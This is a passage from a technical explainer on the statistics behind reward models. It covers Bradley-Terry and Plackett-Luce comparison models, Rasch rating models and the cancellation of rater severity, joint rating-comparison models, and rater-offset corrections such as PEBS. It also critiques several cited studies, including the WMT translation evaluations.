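The choices show the order of the responses but not the sizes of the gaps between their scores. The model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If each response scores one unit higher than the last, the probability of both choices is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. With gaps of five units it is 0.99, and with larger gaps it is higher still. C's score can therefore rise and A's can fall without limit, because nobody voted the other way.

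*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) states that finite scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Here a chain runs from C through B to A, but none runs from A back to C.

Newman's remedy is to assume in advance that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. The scores for A, B and C are then −0.69, 0 and 0.69, so C should beat B two times out of three. The order still comes from Lee and Hana, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the imaginary results. Real votes on both sides would be better evidence. If ten people compared B with C and eight chose C, the estimated gap would be ln(8/2), or 1.39, without any imaginary results.

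### From a score per item to a reward model

The original Bradley-Terry model gives every item its own score, which works well when there are few items and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena as an example, where people compare answers from different language models. Its data covered 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in about 26,000 on average.

Data for training a reward model are much sparser. People typically compare each response only once, so 1,000 responses produce 500 comparisons. If every response had its own score, each pair would have a single vote and no link to any other pair, and all 500 estimated score gaps would be infinite. The developer would also have no score for a response that nobody had judged.

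Springall solved this problem in 1973 by replacing the separate scores with a formula based on each item's features, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's strength from its players. A reward model replaces the formula with a neural network, and the features with a numerical representation of the text. The same network scores all responses, so a comparison between two of them also affects the scores of similar ones, and the network can score text that no one has compared.

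The training target, or loss, follows directly from the Bradley-Terry model. Let r(chosen) and r(rejected) be the network's scores for the two responses in a pair. The derivation, which Lambert gives in full, has three steps:

1. The model's probability for the choice that the person made is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).
2. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with.
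3. Training software minimises rather than maximises, so the sign changes.

The loss for one pair is therefore:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both responses the same score, 0.13 if the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Each training step adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over a batch of pairs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 when the chosen response is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2, so training focuses on the pairs the network ranks wrongly.

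The loss never quite reaches zero, so the problem of infinite scores can return. A network that had memorised its training pairs could keep reducing the loss by pushing their scores further apart. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once to avoid such overfitting. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice could not exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores.

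The method has some theoretical support. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true scores vary smoothly with the features of the text. They also argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the correct order, an argument discussed in a later section.

### What comparisons cannot settle

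Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. Researchers set the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores average 0. This works when a developer only needs the better of two responses, but the scores can't show whether that response is good enough to send to a user.

Comparisons also need links, but between responses rather than raters. Bradley discusses a taste test of four versions of a product in which nobody compared the third with the fourth. People had compared both with the first and second, and the fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time. Without a chain of comparisons connecting two groups of responses, one could add any number to all the scores in one group and fit the data equally well. Cattelan gives the example of two separate studies of drinks.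 Researchers might analyse ratings from both together, but they can combine comparisons only if the studies share at least one drink.

People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so most data for reward models consist of unconnected groups. Scores of 3 and 1 produce the same loss as scores of 103 and 101, so the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses comparisons to train AI agents for software engineering, standardises the scores within each task and group of outcomes to address this.

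This affects developers when they choose the best responses from a large pool of prompts, as they do when filtering training data, but not when they choose the best response to one prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect with small reward models trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned only how responses to the same prompt differed, and another also learned each prompt's average rating. Both then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the second version's selections were rated 0.118 points higher on average, although it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% of pairs correct against 76.1%). In an experiment on another dataset, its advantage over a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss was 0.18 points.

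Existing reward models compare responses to different prompts better than their training loss guarantees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took three models that other developers had trained on comparisons, and adjusted each response's score by subtracting the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. The responses selected using the adjusted scores were 0.15 to 0.33 points less helpful, so the averages must have contained useful information. This is probably because the same network scores responses to every prompt, so signs of quality it learns on one prompt carry over to others.

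Another solution is to have people compare responses to different prompts, which would connect the groups. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping to one prompt, and their theoretical analysis favours comparing across prompts. But a person who compares a poem with an answer about tax has to decide how well each answers its own prompt, which is close to the absolute judgement that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

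Even with a shared network, it matters which pairs people compare. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They also measured how well each dataset's comparisons covered the differences that mattered in the test. Two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest coverage, and the models trained on them ordered about 74% and 75% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on a third dataset, which had the highest coverage, ordered 78% correctly. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82%, because it also learned wider gaps between responses. Four datasets that differ in many ways are only weak evidence for the theory, but collecting more pairs of the wrong kind may be a poor substitute for collecting relevant ones.

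### Rankings of several responses

People can also rank three or more responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, a response's chance is its share of the remaining strength:

P(C, then B, then A) = e^C / (e^C + e^B + e^A) × e^B / (e^B + e^A)

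A, B and C are the scores of the three responses. Newman's scores of −0.69, 0 and 0.69 give strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the probability of this ranking is 2/3.5 × 1/1.5, or 38%, compared with 17% if all three were equally good. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and one can train on these as if they were separate comparisons, although they are not independent. Someone who ranks C above B and B above A has already ranked C above A. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, studied the simpler task of picking only the best item from a set. Under the same kind of model, larger sets made the estimated scores only marginally more accurate for a given number of choices, so there is little statistical reason to make someone read ten responses to pick the best one.

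### What the model assumes

Like the many-facet Rasch model, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score describes each response. Bradley found that this assumption usually held for food. When it didn't, at least one product often had a characteristic the others lacked, and people may have been reacting to that. A later section on measuring several qualities tests whether one score is enough for AI responses.

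A single score also makes preferences transitive, so if B tends to beat A and C tends to beat B, C must tend to beat A. The first two preferences also fix the size of the third in the model, so if each is 75%, the third must be 90%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that real preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. B might beat A on accuracy, C beat B on warmth and A beat C on brevity. A developer whose raters compare each response only once will never see a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three comparisons among the same responses.

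More data does not fix a model that is wrong in this way. Pukdee and colleagues simulated 131,072 comparisons from preferences that fitted the Bradley-Terry model and the same number from preferences that did not. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the model and 6.6 when they did not. In the second case, training had found the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, but no Bradley-Terry model could match the data.

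Finally, the model assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. Thurstone thought it safe to pool different people's judgements of handwriting if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Bradley and Terry's data on roast pork show how pooling can hide such a split. Two judges each compared pork from pigs on three diets, judging every pair of diets five times. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge and seven of ten with the second. With the judges combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like no strong preference.

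Bradley and Terry could see the split because they knew who had made each choice and both judges had compared every pair. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that choices between two responses are not enough on their own to identify the types of rater in a mixed group, and that researchers need rankings of at least three responses. A later section examines how often raters disagree because their preferences differ and how often they disagree because of error.

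## The case for combining ratings and comparisons

A rating model estimates how severe each rater is, whereas in a comparison model severity cancels out because the same rater judges both items. On a third view, the two models belong to one family, and a developer's real choice is which judgements to collect and which information to discard.

Rasch's model and the Bradley-Terry model have similar forms. In Rasch's model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one item is preferred to another are the first item's score minus the second's. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the Bradley-Terry model as Rasch's model with a competitor in place of the question. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, instead describe Rasch's model as a Bradley-Terry model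 in which people are compared only with questions.

A rating model and a comparison model with similar formulas can still give different scores to the same responses. Guaranteeing the same scores requires deriving one model from the other.

### From approvals to comparisons

Suppose that raters see one response at a time and either approve or reject it, which is a rating scale with two categories. By Rasch's model:

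P(approve) = σ(quality − severity)

Let a and b be the qualities of responses A and B, and s the rater's severity. If the two verdicts are independent given these three numbers, then:

P(approves only A) = e^(a−s) / [(1 + e^(a−s)) × (1 + e^(b−s))]

P(approves only B) = e^(b−s) / [(1 + e^(a−s)) × (1 + e^(b−s))]

The denominators are the same. If we know that the rater approved exactly one response, the probability that it was A is therefore:

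e^(a−s) / (e^(a−s) + e^(b−s)) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b)

Each term contains the factor e^(−s), so severity cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry model. Here is the arithmetic for a lenient and a harsh rater when A has quality 1 and B has quality 0:

| | Severity 0 | Severity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves A | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Approves B | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Approves only A | 0.366 | 0.237 |
| Approves only B | 0.134 | 0.087 |
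| Approves exactly one | 0.500 | 0.324 |
| Chance that the one is A | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Among pairs where a rater gives the two responses different ratings, the harsh rater favours A exactly as often as the lenient one. However, the harsh rater gives different ratings in only about 32% of pairs, compared with half for the lenient rater. The calculation is the same as for the pupil who got one of two questions right, whose ability dropped out of the formula, but with the roles swapped.

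Severity cancels exactly only for the logistic curve. If approvals followed a normal curve, the chance that the one approved response is A would be 0.841 at severity 0 and 0.890 at severity 2. Even with the logistic curve, discrimination does not cancel. For a rater with discrimination d, that chance is σ(d × (a − b)), so raters who distinguish sharply between responses still count for more.

Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proved the general result that one can estimate the difficulty of any number of questions without knowing anyone's ability, by taking each person's number of right answers as given. The smallest case is a rater who approves one of two items. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, connected this result to comparisons. He gave the rater's generous or ungenerous mood,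 which Thurstone had left in the error term, its own parameter. The researcher removes this parameter from approvals statistically, by keeping only the split verdicts, while the design of a comparison experiment removes it before there are any data. Neither method requires an assumption about how severity varies among raters.

Andrich adds that this independence from the raters is a hypothesis that needs checking, and that comparing two random samples of raters is a poor check because they should agree anyway. It is better to score the responses once using only the harshest raters and once using only the most lenient. If the gaps between responses differ across the two sets of scores, rater severity has not cancelled out.

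Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, objected that the equivalence rests on an unstated assumption about the population of respondents, which he thought too restrictive to hold often in practice. The algebra above is valid, but it describes only people who, judging each response separately, approved one and rejected the other. A comparison also forces a choice from people who would have approved both or neither, and the derivation cannot show that they choose in the same way.

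### What the derivation discards

To get from approvals to the Bradley-Terry model, we had to discard every pair on which the rater gave both items the same verdict. Andrich discards these pairs because they reveal no difference between the two items. But a developer would want those verdicts when deciding whether either response is good enough to release. In the example, the harsh rater rejects both responses 64% of the time and approves both 3% of the time.

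Converting ratings to comparisons also discards their absolute level and the rater's severity. A supervisor may need to know the severity even if the scores don't depend on it.

In return, the researcher has fewer quantities to estimate. Yang and Ma turn this into a practical method for right-or-wrong data, which works equally well for approvals:

1. For each rater, divide the responses they judged into random pairs, using each response only once.
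2. Keep the pairs in which the rater approved one response and rejected the other.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs as if they were comparisons.

Using each verdict once keeps the pairs independent. If Hana approved A and rejected B and C, counting both "A beats B" and "A beats C" would use her approval of A twice. Yang and Ma prove that the resulting error is close to the smallest any method could achieve, so random pairing loses little information. To recover some of what is lost, they repeat the procedure with new random pairs and average the scores. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) uses the same pairing but fits the scores differently.

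Random pairing avoids a flaw in joint maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting Rasch models. With joint maximum likelihood, if the set of responses is fixed, recruiting more raters never fully removes the error in the scores, because each new rater adds another severity to estimate. Avoiding this flaw should matter most for crowd work, where thousands of people may each judge a handful of responses. However, random pairing can't use a rater who judged only one response.

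A developer who only wants an order is better off asking for comparisons. Comparing two responses always gives some information about their order, whereas approving or rejecting each one does so only when the rater approves one and rejects the other. If the responses' qualities are 1 and 0, this happens at most 53% of the time, when the rater's severity is 0.5. But approvals and rejections also record whether the responses were acceptable.

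### One score behind both kinds of data

A developer need not give up either kind of information. If one quality score lies behind both ratings and comparisons, a single model can use them together. The ratings follow the many-facet Rasch model, here with one criterion:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality_i − severity_j − threshold_k

The comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the same qualities:

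log-odds that i beats h = c × (quality_i − quality_h)

The number c allows people to be sharper, or less sharp, when they compare than when they rate. The derivation from approvals corresponds to c = 1. To fit the model, one looks for the qualities, severities, thresholds and c that maximise the joint log-likelihood:

sum over ratings of log P(observed rating) + sum over comparisons of log P(observed choice)

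When c = 1, the second sum is the ordinary reward model loss with its sign reversed. A reward model could therefore supply the qualities, and training would minimize the sum of the comparison loss and a loss for the ratings.

Adding the two sums assumes that each judgement is separate evidence. If Hana rates A and B and then compares them, she will probably remember her ratings, so her comparison adds less information than a separate judgement would. Comparisons derived from ratings, as in UltraFeedback, add no information, and including them alongside the original ratings would count the same opinions twice.

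### Using a few ratings as anchors

Comparisons alone don't determine a zero point, so it has to be set by convention. Their unit is fixed, since a gap of 1.10 always means that the higher-scoring response wins three times out of four, but comparisons alone can't establish how many points that gap is worth on a seven-point scale. Ratings of a few responses can establish both the zero point and the conversion between scales.

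Suppose eight people out of ten prefer B to A, and six out of ten prefer C to B. The gaps are ln(8/2) = 1.39 and ln(6/4) = 0.41. Lee rated A 5 and B 6, so a gap of 1.39 equals one point on Lee's scale. C is then 0.41 / 1.39 = 0.3 points above B, which gives it a score of 6.3 on that scale although Lee never rated it. This calculation assumes that Lee's points are evenly spaced. The thresholds in the joint model would correct for uneven spacing.

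The anchor ratings make the scores depend on rater severity again. If Hana had rated A and B two points lower than Lee did, C would have come out at 4.3. Two anchors are also the minimum, and an error in either one distorts the whole scale. It is safer to have several people rate about a dozen responses ranging from poor to excellent.

Schools already do something similar. *Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Hamilton, 2021) describes an exercise in which researchers turned comparison scores for calculus answers into grades. For each grade, they looked for the boundary script, the first in the ranking to meet the criteria, and gave every script above it at least that grade.

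"A few" ratings means a few for each connected group of comparisons. One set of anchors can serve hundreds of essays on the same question. But in most reward model data, each prompt is its own group, so anchoring every prompt means rating half of all responses if each prompt has only two. The gains that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got from learning each prompt's average rating suggest that this information can be worth having, but collecting it takes many ratings.

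### Taking the order from people and the scale from a program

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) also combines an order with a scale, but takes the scale from a predictive model instead of human ratings. In one example, about workload, delivery couriers can say which of two routes is harder, but measuring the energy they spend on every route is impractical. A model can predict a number for each route, though perhaps from a poor proxy for effort.

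The first stage fits a comparison model in which each person has a reliability, γ:

P(person u prefers i to h) = F(γ_u × (score_i − score_h))

F is the logistic or normal curve. Someone with a γ near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the scores. Xie and colleagues then keep only the order of the scores and discard the gaps between them.

The second stage, isotonic regression, changes the program's numbers as little as possible so that none contradicts that order. It averages neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. In an example from the paper, four items have true values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the program predicts 12, 22, 29 and 31. People have wrongly ranked the fourth item below the third, so both predictions become 30.

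Xie and colleagues use this example to explain how the result can match the true order better than the people's own ranking does, since a tie has replaced a mistake. But the program already had the order right, and the adjustment raised its sum of squared errors, the usual measure, from 90 to 108.

The paper's main guarantee does not cover such cases. It applies when the people's ranking is entirely correct and the program's numbers order at least one pair differently, and under those conditions the adjusted numbers are closer to the truth than the program's. The chance that the ranking is correct approaches 1 as comparisons accumulate, if the items are far enough apart and the human consensus is accurate. Another theorem shows that when people differ in reliability, modelling the differences gives more precise scores. A third bounds the damage from a faulty ranking, and the bound grows with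 the expected number of pairs in the wrong order.

Xie and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used 490 documents with known reading levels, simulated comparisons, and a predictor made by adding errors to the true levels. In the second, 300 people made 8,700 comparisons of 30 images of dots. They saw complete images, while a simple computer vision program counted the dots in damaged copies. The table shows results for the version of the method that ranked best in each experiment. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order.

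| | Comparisons alone | Program alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, rank correlation | 0.375 | 0.399 | 0.410 |
| Reading level, error | 8.66 | 29.00 | 8.12 |
| Dots, rank correlation | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| Dots, error | 65.16 | 11.75 | 9.59 |

The result for the dots is more convincing because real people made the judgements. Combining ratings and comparisons cut the program's error by 18%. The comparisons alone ordered the images as well as the program did but had a very large error, as expected, because their scores are not in units of dots.

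The reading results are more mixed. Xie and colleagues tried seven ways of aggregating the comparisons, and with six of them the combination had a lower error than the comparisons alone. The exception was the plain Bradley-Terry model, where combining raised the error from 7.76 to 8.10. In three of the seven cases, the combined ranking was less accurate than the program's. When the researchers swapped pairs in the human ranking, performance declined gradually up to about 400 swaps and collapsed beyond about 500. The main guarantee does not explain these gains, since no ranking in either experiment was perfect.

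The participants had also estimated the number of dots in each image, so Xie and colleagues could calibrate the program with those estimates instead of the comparisons. The comparisons worked better for all four kinds of image damage. Xie and colleagues attribute this to individual biases and inconsistent scales in the estimates, which a severity model is meant to correct.

Severity-corrected ratings could replace the program, though Xie and colleagues did not test this. The comparisons would then override the ratings whenever the two disagreed about order, even if there were few comparisons. The joint likelihood would instead weigh the two by how much evidence each provides.

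### Do both formats measure the same quality?

Every joint model assumes that people judge the same quality when they rate and when they compare. This assumption could fail if, for example, raters who see one response check its facts, while people who see two side by side choose the more confident one. Suppose the ratings give a response a score of 2, with a standard error of 0.6, and the comparisons give it a score of 0, with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each score by its precision gives a joint score of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.19. This standard error is smaller than that of either source alone, even though the two contradict each other, and the joint score would mostly reflect whichever kind of judgement the developer had collected more of.

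Some evidence from outside AI supports combining the two. Andrich describes a study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough, who had people from four communities respond directly to descriptions of life-changing events. Fifty-one items fitted the Rasch model and had the same relative positions in all four groups. Two groups of students then compared five of these items in pairs, and the results matched the earlier ones after the researchers adjusted the zero and unit of the scale. They used the five items to place the other 46 on the same scale. But they had already removed the items that behaved differently across groups, and adjusting the zero and unit with only five items leaves just three degrees of freedom for testing the match.

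In education, Whitehouse and Pollitt cite an Australian study in which about twenty school staff compared thirty stories by children aged six to twelve. The comparison scores correlated at 0.921 with an experienced examiner's marks. Six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds write so differently that almost any sensible method would rank most of the stories correctly. Hamilton reports a rank correlation of 0.91 on a mathematics exam for sixteen-year-olds, where the range of ability was presumably narrower.

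Two good answers to the same prompt are usually much closer in quality than these stories were, so the format can affect the result more. Later sections describe a study of paintings that combined both formats, a reward model that the chip company NVIDIA trained on both for its paper *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and evidence that people's ratings and comparisons of AI responses often disagree. They also cover Thurstonian IRT, which extends the link between the two models to several qualities at once.

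Before relying on a joint model, a developer can check whether ratings and comparisons measure the same quality. This requires collecting both kinds of judgement on some of the same responses, preferably from different people, and fitting the model twice, once with a single quality for each response and once with separate qualities for ratings and comparisons. If the second version predicts new judgements clearly better, the two formats are measuring different things, and the developer has to decide which one to train the language model to improve.

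## Harsh and lenient raters

Hana gives ratings two points lower than Lee. A developer can ask her to compare responses instead, so that her severity cancels out, or estimate the two-point difference and add it to her ratings. The better choice depends on how accurately the developer can estimate her severity and on what the scores are for.

Correcting for a difference in severity adds some error because the difference has to be estimated. Suppose that each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and that Lee and Hana have both rated the same eight responses. The average gap between their ratings estimates the difference in severity with a standard error of √(2/8) = 0.5 points. When one person rates two responses, the difference between the ratings has a standard error of 1.41. When Lee rates one and Hana the other, and we correct for severity, the standard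 error is only slightly larger, at 1.50. With eight shared responses, the two raters are therefore almost interchangeable for judging individual responses, as long as Hana's severity stays constant.

Errors in severity estimates matter more when ratings are averaged. If Lee rates 1,000 answers from one AI system and Hana rates 1,000 from another, the random errors nearly vanish from both averages, but the half-point error in the severity estimate remains because it shifts all of Hana's ratings in the same direction. If each of them had rated 500 answers from each system, severity would have cancelled out of the difference between the averages, and nobody would have needed to estimate it.

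### Fifteen raters and nineteen summarising systems

For a test on real data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed the 6,312 ratings that the fifteen raters in OpenAI's summarisation project gave to summaries from 19 systems. The systems included language models trained in various ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

At least two people had rated 371 of the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on these with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for content coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy.

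These values look low compared with the raw rate of agreement. Two raters gave exactly the same rating for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. But most accuracy ratings were 7s, and two people who each give 7s at random to 80% of summaries will both give a 7 to 64% of them. Kappa excludes agreement expected by chance, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to the lopsided ratings.

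Under the many-facet Rasch model, three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems. By average rating, the top two language models, T5 and then another model, had both been trained to imitate example summaries, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. One of the two has 1.3 billion parameters, while T5 has 11 billion. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

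This conclusion is doubtful because most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on. A consistently harsh rater should therefore have lowered every system's average by about the same amount, with little effect on the ranking.

The bigger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system. Take the model for one system, and add 1 to the quality of all its summaries and 1 to the severity of all its raters:

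(quality + 1) − difficulty − (severity + 1) − threshold
= quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The model fits the ratings exactly as well as before, but the system's average quality is now one logit higher. Ratings of one system alone therefore cannot show whether it is better or worse than another. Comparing systems requires a constraint that links the 19 models, and the obvious one is that each rater has the same severity in all of them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let severity differ from model to model, found that it did, and describe no other constraint that would link the models.

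The scores might still be comparable under a convention, such as making the raters' severities average zero in every model. Such a convention is legitimate if the same people scored every system and, as a group, were equally strict with each. But then the raw averages are fair too, so something other than rater severity must have caused the new ranking. This is certainly true of part of the change, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler model with no terms for the raters, and it had already moved one of the two human-feedback models from third place to second.

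Fitting a separate model to each system also leaves little overlap between raters within each model. The 371 summaries with two or more raters average about 20 per system, and linking fifteen raters in a chain of pairs takes at least 14 shared summaries. The estimate of rater 10's severity towards the eventual winner may therefore rest on very little data. Rater 10 may also simply have disliked that system's summaries. In that case, a model fitted to that system alone would treat the dislike as harshness and raise the system's score to compensate.

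Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding the system as another facet but could not estimate the model. This is probably because each summary comes from only one system, so raising a system's score and lowering the scores of all its summaries would not affect the fit. A simpler remedy would be to put every summary into one model, with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated qualities by system. All 371 shared summaries would then help link the raters. Until somebody does this, the finding that some raters are harsher than others is much more secure than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept.

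### An offset and a slope for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the ratings alone and corrects a reward model's predictions of them. The data come from PRISM, a collection in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everybody's preferences, then fitted a line for each rater j:

rating = slope_j × reward + offset_j + error

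This model is the factor model for continuous ratings, with offsets as the intercepts (low for harsh raters), slopes as the loadings, and the reward model's score in place of the unknown quality. Because the reward model scores everyone's responses on one scale, raters can be compared even if they have rated none of the same responses. However, an offset may reflect more than a rater's severity. If the reward model scores the kind of answer that one person tends to receive too highly, that person will look harsh.

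Lines fitted to a handful of ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each one towards the average:

corrected offset = w × own offset + (1 − w) × average offset

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets among raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The same method, called empirical Bayes shrinkage, also applies to the slope.

In Raj's estimates for PRISM, the offsets have a variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points, and individual ratings scatter around the common line with a standard deviation of 23.5. For a rater with five ratings, V is roughly 23.5² / 5 = 110, so w is 0.51. If those ratings average 20 points below the reward model's predictions, PEBS lowers the offset by about 10 points. With twenty such ratings, w is 0.81 and PEBS lowers the offset by 16 points.

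Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by predicting held-out ratings. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Correction to the reward model | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everybody. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes by 0.74%, so on PRISM severity matters far more than differences in spread. The gain from offsets remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information, which means the gain comes from knowing how high a person's ratings usually run. The remaining error of 23 points is still large, and most of what makes a PRISM rating hard to predict is something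 other than severity.

The improvement shrank to 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when the test ratings came from unseen conversations. P-GenRM, which groups raters into learned types, did better on the second test (8.13%) but needs extra computation for each prediction. PEBS requires about five ratings per person, and with three it did worse than the common line. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Demographic data could not replace individual ratings, since only gender, of six characteristics, had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

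The split between offset and slope does not carry over to every dataset. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful AI responses were, the full method reduced the error by 9.66%, but correcting only offsets or only slopes increased it. On MultiPref, which uses a five-point preference scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was under 0.5%. A linear model with normally distributed errors suits a slider from 0 to 100 better than a few ordered categories.

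PEBS also failed badly with two base models, the language models from which Raj built the reward models. The error rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. However, these tests did not compare individual human raters. They used HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five criteria as if they were five people and trained the reward models to predict only coherence. When Raj trained them to predict verbosity instead, the same two base models showed gains of about 43% on coherence.

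Both failing reward models gave nearly the same coherence score to everything. Raj regards this as a symptom rather than a proven cause, but it is a plausible cause because slopes estimated from scores that hardly vary are very imprecise. On PRISM itself, the method worked with all three reward models Raj tried, including one from the Llama family. Anyone who fits slopes should first check that the reward model's scores vary.

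### Why the preferred response stays the same

Raj proves that PEBS cannot change which of two responses the reward model expects a rater to prefer, provided that the rater's slope is positive. The proof takes one line. If the reward model gives two responses scores of r₁ and r₂, the difference between the predicted ratings is:

(slope × r₁ + offset) − (slope × r₂ + offset)
= slope × (r₁ − r₂)

The offset cancels in the difference between a rater's two ratings, as severity does in a comparison, and a positive slope does not change the sign of that difference. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, a generous rater with a slope of 8 and an offset of 50 should rate them 66 and 58. A harsh rater with a slope of 3 and an offset of 30 should rate them 36 and 33, so both raters prefer the first response.

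The reward model accordingly predicted 68.34% of PRISM pairs correctly both with PEBS and with one line for all raters. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the accuracy. A developer who uses a reward model only to pick the best of several answers gains nothing from this kind of correction. Rater severity also does not explain the 32% of pairs that the reward model gets wrong, at least once training is over.

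Differences in severity can still make training data wrong if someone builds comparisons from different people's ratings. Lee gave A a 5 and Hana gave B a 4, so a script that compared those scores would record that A beat B, even though Lee, the only person who saw both, preferred B. Comparing only ratings from the same person avoids this.

A correction can also make predictions more or less confident without reversing them. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out PRISM pairs fell by 5.7% on average, though it barely changed for the typical pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But the loss depends on the difference between two scores, and a rater's offset cancels out of that difference, so the gain seems more likely to come from the slopes.

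Raj also relabelled the preference pairs using the corrected scores and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The correction may not have caused these gains, because the uncorrected scores would have put each rater's pairs in the same order. A fair comparison would include models trained on pairs relabelled using the uncorrected scores.

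### From ranking to rating in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have switched between ratings and comparisons twice, partly because some raters are harsher than others. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) reports that in 2006 the organisers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, had people rate entries from 1 to 5 for fluency and for preserved meaning. The organisers normalised the scores because people used the scales differently. Two years later they abandoned the scales, which had taken longer and produced less agreement than ranking.

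Under the new method, relative ranking, each person ranked five translations of the same sentence, which gave ten pairwise comparisons. Differences in rater severity cancelled out, but other problems appeared. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, notes that rankings did not show how far a good system fell short of a perfect translation. A system could also rank lower because it was compared too often with the human translation, or higher because it was often compared with a poor competitor.

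In 2016 WMT tried direct assessment, in which people rate one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, reported a high correlation with relative ranking and estimated that each system needed about two and a half hours of rating, compared with eight hours of ranking. WMT made direct assessment its main method the following year. To remove severity, the organisers standardised each person's scores:

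z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

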